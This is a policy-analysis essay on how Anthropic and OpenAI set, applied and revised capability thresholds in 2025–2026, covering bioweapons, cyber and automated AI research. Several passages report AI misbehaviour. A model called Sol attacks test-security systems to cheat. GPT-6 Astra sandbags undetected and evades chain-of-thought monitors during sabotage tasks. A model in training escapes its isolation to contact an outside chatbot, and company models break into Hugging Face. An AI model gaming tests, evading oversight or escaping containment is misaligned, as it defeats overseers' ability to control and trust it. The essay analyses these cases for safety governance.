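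The same argument makes the eleven-month gap in the biological classifiers, reported by The Next Web, look worse. Tens of thousands of contractors had access to unguarded models without having to jailbreak or steal them, which was the danger Anthropic had said mattered most.

Later evidence hasn't settled whether Opus 4 was over the line. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant help for novices, but it was too small to rule out that the models doubled their success. By September 2026 Anthropic was more definite about a newer model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Even if Opus 4 was below the line, the precaution gave Anthropic more than a year of practice with safeguards that it now clearly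 needs.

The same problem also arose at the next threshold in the September decision. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the new model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon. It kept the biological safeguards from the previous Fable model.

### Cyber: GPT-6 Astra, August to December 2026

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

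Testers can easily check whether an exploit works and whether a person helped. The words "many", "hardened" and "critical" are more open to argument. Breaking into one well-defended browser would clearly be alarming, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and tests over the previous few days that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing.

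Another pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to strengthen the systems it trains models on. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted one large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. OpenAI says its work on protections against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from the Critical decision and how much from the break-in.

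These pauses were narrower than the one OpenAI promises in its framework, which would halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified the safeguards. OpenAI had only said it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical, and it may have specified the safeguards internally before it confirmed the classification. But a precautionary classification should trigger the same requirements as a confirmed one, because otherwise a company could avoid the halt by delaying confirmation.

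OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement. It had tested Astra on ExploitBench, where models write exploits for known flaws, and Astra scored 100%. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run on the target far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. During the test it also discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack.

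Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that, when someone opened a web page file, escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can do the kind of work the first condition describes, but weaker evidence that it can do so against "many" critical systems, since the published examples come from a few targets. Still, it would be reckless to wait for more examples once a model can break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

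OpenAI needed safeguards against malicious users and against the model itself. For the second danger, it based a test on the Hugging Face incident, giving models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, though it solved some of the tasks legitimately.

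The company released Astra on 3 September, with three main restrictions:

- Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first. Access for other defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
- Accounts that OpenAI assessed as higher risk got more refusals.
- Monitors checked the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools, and could stop a task.

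OpenAI warned that these measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user might have to review an action before the model could continue, while a task running through the company's programming interface would stop. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. Those weaknesses would remain open to attackers using other tools.

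OpenAI's safeguards include monitors that depend partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI reported in its release document that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it did so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. These findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in ordinary tests Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol. Still, Astra's ability to evade the monitors weakens the second layer of protection and makes a low score on any future capability test harder to trust.

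The UK AI Security Institute published its own results on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The institute had hardened this one and had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network without help in every completed run, while Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

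The institute thinks this result supports the Critical rating of both models. It is mostly evidence about the second condition, carrying out a whole attack, on which OpenAI had published less. However, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than the institute intended. The testers had also turned off the safeguards, so the test did not measure how easily an ordinary customer could get the same help.

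### Automated AI research: a line that kept moving

In October 2024 Anthropic added an AI research threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically speeding up progress. Its February 2026 policy replaced these with a single threshold, which Anthropic reworded in April and July.

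Under the July wording, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the previous rate.
2. AI's automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
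3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in an ordinary year and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' worth of progress, an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still triples, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which ordinarily takes three years.

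Cotra (2026) extends this calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so speeding up their work doesn't speed up improvements in methods by the same amount. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement in methods requires nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten as the easy ideas run out. Anthropic staff informally reported a figure of about 12. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that a company could reach the threshold only after AI had changed its daily work almost completely.

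Anthropic described its April changes, including the one to this threshold, as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged some substantive changes to match its original intent. The July change settled the harder question of whether AI counts as doubling the rate of progress when it only prevents a slowdown. Suppose a company's models improve by 10 points a year. Good ideas then become harder to find, and progress would fall to 5 points a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 10. The rate is double what it would be without the tools, but no higher than before.

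Anthropic decided that this would not count. It now compares the current rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. The second comparison must cover at least three model generations. Anthropic reasoned that a steady overall rate may well stay steady, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That makes sense for this purpose, but the threshold would miss a different danger in the example, where half of the company's progress would depend on AI and its staff might understand much less of their own research.

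### The evidence on automated research, from February to October

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff about how they used the models. A review METR published in May found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

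METR's more important objection was that the report mostly left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. Anthropic planned corrections, and METR covered them in a second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

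By August, Anthropic was relying more on estimates of acceleration. A security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, finds that the company kept its "low" rating for this risk with noticeably less conviction because its best tests were saturated. The public version of the report put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

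METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than 2" was true of that figure, but "about 2" would have been much more informative. Any sharp threshold has this weakness, because a company can truthfully report which side of the line its best estimate falls on without disclosing that the estimate is very close to it.

In September, Anthropic was still reporting that its newest model's effect on research was in line with existing trends. In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the acceleration threshold, which it calls an early warning threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed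 it. The two organisations therefore disagreed less than METR's headline finding suggests.

METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its November work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

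Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. If this is read as an ordinary error range, there was roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Under the decision rule for unclear results, a 40% chance would justify treating the first condition as met even if a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm.

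The error range leaves out some sources of uncertainty. With other reasonable methods, METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The index covers well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower. Many of the tests behind the index are also close to saturated.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, read the public report and concluded that the threshold had already been crossed. That is a fair reading, since 1.9 is about 2 and the policy requires only that AI is "plausibly" a substantial cause. The third condition, that the trend will lead to further acceleration, is less certain because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow it down.

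### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic announced its decision in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared the successive versions. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, the company added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

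In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as over the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

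The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The card included a summary by METR (2026), which had tested the model in September and thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. However, METR found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

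The two documents are consistent because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's rate of progress. The threshold explicitly allows for expectations, which is sensible because a test score measures a finished model and so reflects research that people and AI systems did months earlier. If Anthropic waited until the growth rate of its scores had clearly doubled, the acceleration would be well under way before any safeguards took effect.

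But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check. The filing doesn't identify the future models, or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing them.

Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself require Anthropic to pause. Its policy lists what the company plans to do at this point:

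- carry out ambitious research into protecting its systems from the most capable attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined
- publish its progress in Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews

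The second item responds to Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as AI takes over more of its work. The policy also recommends a higher standard for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even the best-funded states couldn't use its models or steal their weights to cause a catastrophe, and that its own executives couldn't misuse them either. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone, but it does promise to delay its development in two situations. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, it would wait until it met the standard or lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models could make strong arguments for their safety, it would wait until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

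The policy leaves unclear whether outside review is now mandatory. It requires review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. Anthropic has determined that the threshold is met but hasn't named a model that meets it. It could therefore argue that the rule doesn't apply yet, although its own plan for the threshold includes outside review. On 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

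In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had predicted that if a model technically crossed a laboratory's threshold but seemed harmless, the laboratory would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. In November, Anthropic did nearly the opposite when it declared the threshold met before it thought any current model had crossed it. This may be partly because a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to disclose risks early, since investors can sue if it omits something important.

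### The three decisions compared

| | Biology, May 2025 | Cyber, August–September 2026 | AI research, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How clear the line was | Clear about the attacker, vague about how much help counts | Clear about the task, vague about how many systems | A number, but one that is hard to measure in time |
| Basis for the decision | Could not rule it out | Could not rule it out, then confirmed it | Expected it from future models |
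| Whether safeguards were ready | Mostly, but one large route had no classifiers | No, so OpenAI delayed parts of the work | Anthropic had plans and was still working out the implications |
| Who could check | Anthropic, since outsiders can't repeat its trial | Software makers and a government institute | METR, with most of its key evidence redacted |

The only threshold with a number in it, "double the rate of progress", was the hardest to apply because Anthropic has to choose an index and a starting period, and guess what would have happened without AI. OpenAI's cyber threshold has no number, but a single working exploit against a hardened browser was evidence that did not depend on the choice of method. Biology has no comparable evidence because nobody can responsibly test whether a plan leads to a working weapon.

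The same difference affects who can check each claim. The people who maintain a browser can confirm that a flaw is real, and the UK institute could run Astra on its own network. METR needed weeks inside the company to check the claim about research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, because the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

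Even METR's access depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The METR assessment says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing all of it might therefore not have ended the argument, but it would have let other people take part.

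In all three cases the company made the decision itself and chose the cautious classification, which is encouraging. But the consequences were very different. Anthropic's biology decision activated safeguards the company had mostly finished, and its decision on AI research did not by itself require any delay. Only OpenAI's decision interrupted work on a model, and OpenAI made it just after its own models had broken into another company.

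## Changing a threshold after it has been set

Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, then declared in November that it had been met. Developers need to revise thresholds because they write them before they know much about the systems involved, and METR lists a process for updates among the common elements of the companies' policies. But a company can also use a revision to avoid the safeguards that the threshold would require.

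### Four reasons to change a threshold

A company can have four kinds of reason for a change, and each needs different evidence.

| Reason | Evidence that would support it | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model was wrong | An incident, trial or expert study showing that the harm takes more, less or different help than the company assumed | The description of the attacker, the harm or the skill |
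| The measure stopped working | Models with the same score do very differently on the real task, or nearly every model passes | The test |
| Defences improved | Attacks that used to succeed now fail or do less damage | The level of skill, or the choice of safeguards |
| Compliance became costly | Bills, delays, or rivals that skip the same safeguards | The required safeguards |

Outsiders can use the last column to check the stated reason for a change. If a company says its threat model was wrong, but the only edit removes an expensive safeguard, the real reason was probably cost.

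Better defences in society can justify a higher threshold. In the hospital example, the 5% threshold came from a limit of $100 million of damage a year, 200 gangs and $10 million of damage per success. Suppose hospitals start keeping backups that attackers can't reach, and the damage per success falls to $4 million. It now takes 25 successes to reach the limit, so the threshold can rise to 12.5%. But if the number of gangs has also doubled, the threshold can rise only to 6.25%. A company that cites better backups as a reason to raise its threshold should therefore also check whether the number of attackers has changed.

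A developer can reasonably replace one of its own safeguards with a better one, but it should leave the capability threshold where it is, because a better filter doesn't change what the model can do.

Cost can also be a legitimate reason, since some safeguards cost more than the harm they prevent. But an expensive safeguard is not evidence that the capability has become less dangerous, so the company should keep the threshold, drop the safeguard and admit that it is accepting more risk.

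### Replication and new weapons

In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for self-copying models into a checkpoint. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that models at that level didn't need ASL-3 protections. Its changelog gives no evidence for this conclusion, such as a study of how much harm a model with that level of skill could do.

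OpenAI made a similar change six months later. OpenAI (2023) had rated a model Critical if it could survive and copy itself with minimal instructions, because such a model would be very difficult to control. The 2025 framework moved this skill to the research list, which has no thresholds. The two companies' similar conclusions are some evidence that the danger was less urgent than it had seemed in 2023, although both companies also benefited from the change.

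In the same month as its checkpoint decision, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its 2023 policy:

- It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, which on one reading it had to do first.
- Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.
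- It hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged the risk from all four to be minimal. It responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps systematically. In the other three cases it changed the rule, by allowing six months between tests and dropping the prespecified tests and the numerical buffer. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, and a three-day delay hardly matters. But if a company usually responds to a breach by relaxing the rule, its staff have less reason to take the next rule seriously.

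Anthropic has also repeatedly changed its higher weapons threshold. It added the threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. By early 2026 the threshold covered models that could help moderately resourced teams, and in May Anthropic narrowed it to models that could replace a rare specialist.

The May rewording is consistent with a revised threat model, because Anthropic changed its description of the attacker and of the help a model would give. It was also convenient, since Anthropic had just acknowledged that many existing models met a literal reading of the old wording. For a model over the current threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats. The changelog doesn't list which models met the old wording but not the new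 one, so outsiders can't tell how much of this work the change postponed.

### OpenAI's changes of April 2025

When OpenAI cut its four levels to two, thezvi conceded that every decent model was already at least "medium", but argued that the lower levels gave people a scale for thinking about how dangerous different models were. A published score is useful even if it triggers no requirements, because outsiders can watch a model approach the High threshold. OpenAI could have kept the lower levels for this purpose without attaching requirements to them.

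OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. In the 2023 version, a model reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, an ability OpenAI described as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. OpenAI now handles the risk through other rules, such as limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying.

thezvi found OpenAI's argument, that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, "entirely unpersuasive", and reports that OpenAI's own model o3 recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. That recommendation seems right. A tool that could control a country could plausibly do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would meet the definition. Persuasion may still fail OpenAI's other criteria, because it is hard to measure and its harm can build up slowly, but the research categories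 exist for risks that fail some of the criteria.

OpenAI also made its Critical threshold for cybersecurity easier to reach. In 2023 the first condition required a model to find and exploit zero-days "across all software projects", which no tester could confirm. The 2025 version requires this only for many well-protected critical systems. The announcement of the new framework didn't mention this change. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the new threshold still sounded "extremely high". Astra met it less than 17 months after OpenAI published it.

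One clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival releases a model without safeguards. The reason for relaxing them is the burden of keeping them, and OpenAI handles this in roughly the right way, by describing the trigger in advance and changing the safeguards instead of the threshold. The main weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the clause's four conditions. Anthropic has a stricter rule for a similar case. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

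### The rewrite OpenAI promised in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework again. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was revising it because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in a document dating mostly from 2023. OpenAI wanted the new version to combine its safeguards for training and release and to better reflect the environments in which models operate.

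The new version does not appear to have come out by early December. OpenAI classified Astra under the existing framework on 1 September. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still uses the Tracked Categories and the High and Critical levels.

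The closest thing to a replacement is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which appeared the next day and sets out safeguards by stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, and a central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour, along with filters and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also investigates misuse. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

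OpenAI had good evidence for these changes. The Hugging Face break-in mainly involved a research model that the company didn't plan to release. On 20 September another model in training got past its isolation through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes, but that stopping the work took about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Both incidents happened before release, while most of the 2025 framework's requirements at the High level apply at release.

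OpenAI was right to add safeguards before it finished the new text. But the existing framework still ties requirements mainly to High and Critical, while the company's daily practice also depends on the stage. Until OpenAI combines the two, outsiders will find it hard to tell which of the newer safeguards are commitments and which it could drop without changing its framework.

### How a number ages

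A numerical threshold can go out of date even if nobody's view of the danger changes. American export controls on fast computers are a long-running example. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second, and in 1994 it raised the figure to 1,500 million. It then began treating groups of countries differently. This table gives the speed above which civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia needed an individual licence.

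| Announced | Millions of theoretical operations per second |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Ordinary computers kept catching up with it. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer by boasting that the government had classified it as a weapon.

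A computer that was fast enough to help design a weapon in 1995 was just as useful for that in 2002, but it had become much harder to control. Buyers could get similar machines elsewhere or link several cheaper ones together. In a 1998 study of these controls, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Patrick Homer argued that a workable limit has to be above the speed of machines that governments can't control and below the speed that dangerous uses require. If machines that governments can't control are already fast enough for those uses, no limit will work. AI developers face the same problem once anyone can download a model over the threshold.

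Congress tried to make these changes more careful by requiring the president to justify them, but such a requirement achieves little if nobody can reject a poor justification. Under a 1997 law, the president had to report on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security before raising the level at which exporters had to notify the government. The change could take effect only after 180 days, which Congress later cut to 60. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined the 2002 increase and found that the president's report concentrated on availability and did not fully address the law's requirements. The higher limit was already in force by then.

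The government has also tightened controls when a measure stopped working. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had slower connections. A year later officials dropped the connection limit, so the A800 needed a licence too.

### The 10^26-operation line

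California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The same figure had appeared in a presidential order in October 2023.

In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, training methods become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a level of skill that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, which is close to the European Union's threshold of 10^25. A limit on training compute therefore becomes too loose as methods improve and can miss more strong models, whereas the export limit became too strict as computers improved. The training limit can also catch more weak models over time, because as computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to pass 10^26 with mediocre models.

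Under SB 53, a developer that has trained one model above the threshold and earns more than $500 million a year must publish a framework, even if most of its models are below the threshold. But it must publish a safety report before release only for each frontier model, so it could legally release a very capable model below the threshold without a report.

California's Department of Technology must assess these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend updates, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can adjust its own compute threshold without new legislation, which seems better for a number that goes out of date this fast. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, so falling compute needs don't weaken it. Even a compute threshold used only to choose which developers to examine must be set low enough and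 reviewed often.

### Do thresholds move when they bind?

Critics charge that companies change their thresholds when those thresholds would force them to do something they would rather not do. The companies reply that the early thresholds were guesses, and that they learned which ones were wrong by testing real models.

This reply predates the changes. In December 2023, OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and promised to keep refining them. But honest guesses should sometimes turn out too loose as well as too strict, so it matters whether the changes go in both directions and when they are made.

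| Change | Direction | Was the rule about to bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic turned self-copying into a checkpoint, October 2024 | Looser | Unclear |
| OpenAI removed persuasion, April 2025 | Looser | Not yet, since its published scores were "medium" at most |
| OpenAI reworded its Critical cyber threshold, April 2025 | Stricter | No |
| Anthropic excluded more insiders from ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Looser | Yes, eight days later |
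| Anthropic reworded its new-weapons threshold, May 2026 | Looser | Yes, on a literal reading |
| OpenAI added safeguards during research, from August 2026 | Stricter | An incident had just shown the old rules were too weak |

This record partly supports the critics. Both times an existing rule was about to constrain Anthropic, the company loosened it. The February 2026 rewrite of its policy also came at a convenient time. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models, and the new policy dropped this requirement. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, and that report served much of the same purpose.

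Other decisions are evidence against the charge. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its framework. Two weeks later it applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra, even though this was to its disadvantage and it could have finished the rewrite first. In November, Anthropic declared that its automated-research threshold had been met, under wording it had chosen only four months earlier.

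Early test results would lead even an honest company to loosen its rules more often than it tightened them. Suppose a company sets ten thresholds and makes five of them too strict and five too loose. As its models improve, they reach the strict ones first, and staff can see that the safeguards aren't preventing much harm. Staff notice the loose ones only later, perhaps when a model below the threshold does something dangerous, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

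The charge that companies change thresholds to avoid safeguards is plausible, but the record can't prove it. Outsiders could judge better if companies changed thresholds in a way that a company trying to avoid safeguards would find hard to imitate.

### A procedure for revision

A sound revision has five steps:

1. Decide in advance what will trigger a review, such as a yearly date, a serious incident, or a test that nearly every model passes.
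2. Make the change before anyone knows the test results it will affect. If testing of a model has begun, judge that model by the old threshold.
3. Publish the old and new texts side by side, along with the reason and the evidence.
4. State which past models would be on a different side of the new threshold.
5. Get approval from someone outside the company who is free to refuse.

The fourth step, applying the new threshold to old models, takes little effort and would reveal a lot. Suppose a company's last five models gave teams attacking the practice hospital an uplift of 2, 4, 6, 9 and 14 percentage points. The company wants to raise its threshold from 5 points to 8 and calls this a clarification. Under the new threshold, the model with 6 points would no longer need safeguards, so the change is substantive. If no model's classification changed, readers could more easily believe that the company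 had only made the wording clearer.

The second and fifth steps should apply only when a company loosens a rule. When it tightens one, the change should take effect at once and cover models already in testing. A 180-day wait like the one Congress required for computers would be dangerous if the old threshold was too loose, because skill would grow by a factor of about 3.2 in that time at the 3.6-month doubling time used earlier. Even when a company loosens a rule, a month is probably long enough for an outside reviewer to read the evidence.

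Companies could object that this procedure would force them to keep bad rules. In 2024 Anthropic concluded from its own shortfalls that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance. But it mostly needed flexibility in its tests, and a company can replace a test without following the procedure as long as the threshold stays the same. The old new-weapons wording was a mistake in the threshold itself, but an outside reviewer could have approved a correction within days. Anthropic would have had to list the models that met the old wording, but it had already acknowledged that there were many.

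### What the law and the companies require

SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires anyone to approve the change.

| Step | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Anthropic | OpenAI |
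|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers set in advance | Yearly review | None for thresholds in the current policy | A rival's release without comparable safeguards |
| Change before the result is known | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Published comparison | New text and reasons within 30 days | New text by the day it takes effect, with the differences recorded | A summary of the 2025 changes |
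| Past models reclassified | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside approval | Not required | The board approves, after consulting the Trust | Company leaders decide on safeguards, and a board committee oversees them |

Anthropic's rule on publication is stricter than SB 53, which would let a company loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. By May 2026, Anthropic had also published marked-up comparisons for four of its seven revisions, but not for the two largest, in October 2024 and February 2026, where readers needed them most.

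In March 2025 Anthropic promised to reconsider all of its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards, but its current policy doesn't repeat this promise. The policy does say that Anthropic will try not to make the goals in its safety roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This is a good rule, and Anthropic could apply it to thresholds as well.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. This gives developers a reason to take their promises seriously, but it also makes leaving a strict promise in the framework riskier than amending it. The duty to justify material changes is meant to limit such amendments, but the law doesn't specify what counts as an adequate justification, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material.

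The legal duties may not cover the thresholds that matter most. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definitions in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI formally assesses that document at least once a year, and that those who can propose updates include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. But OpenAI still makes decisions about its models under the Preparedness Framework. If the duty to publish and justify changes covers only the compliance documents, a company could loosen the thresholds it actually uses without publishing or justifying the change. Legislators could prevent this by applying the duty to any threshold a company uses to decide whether to train or release a model.
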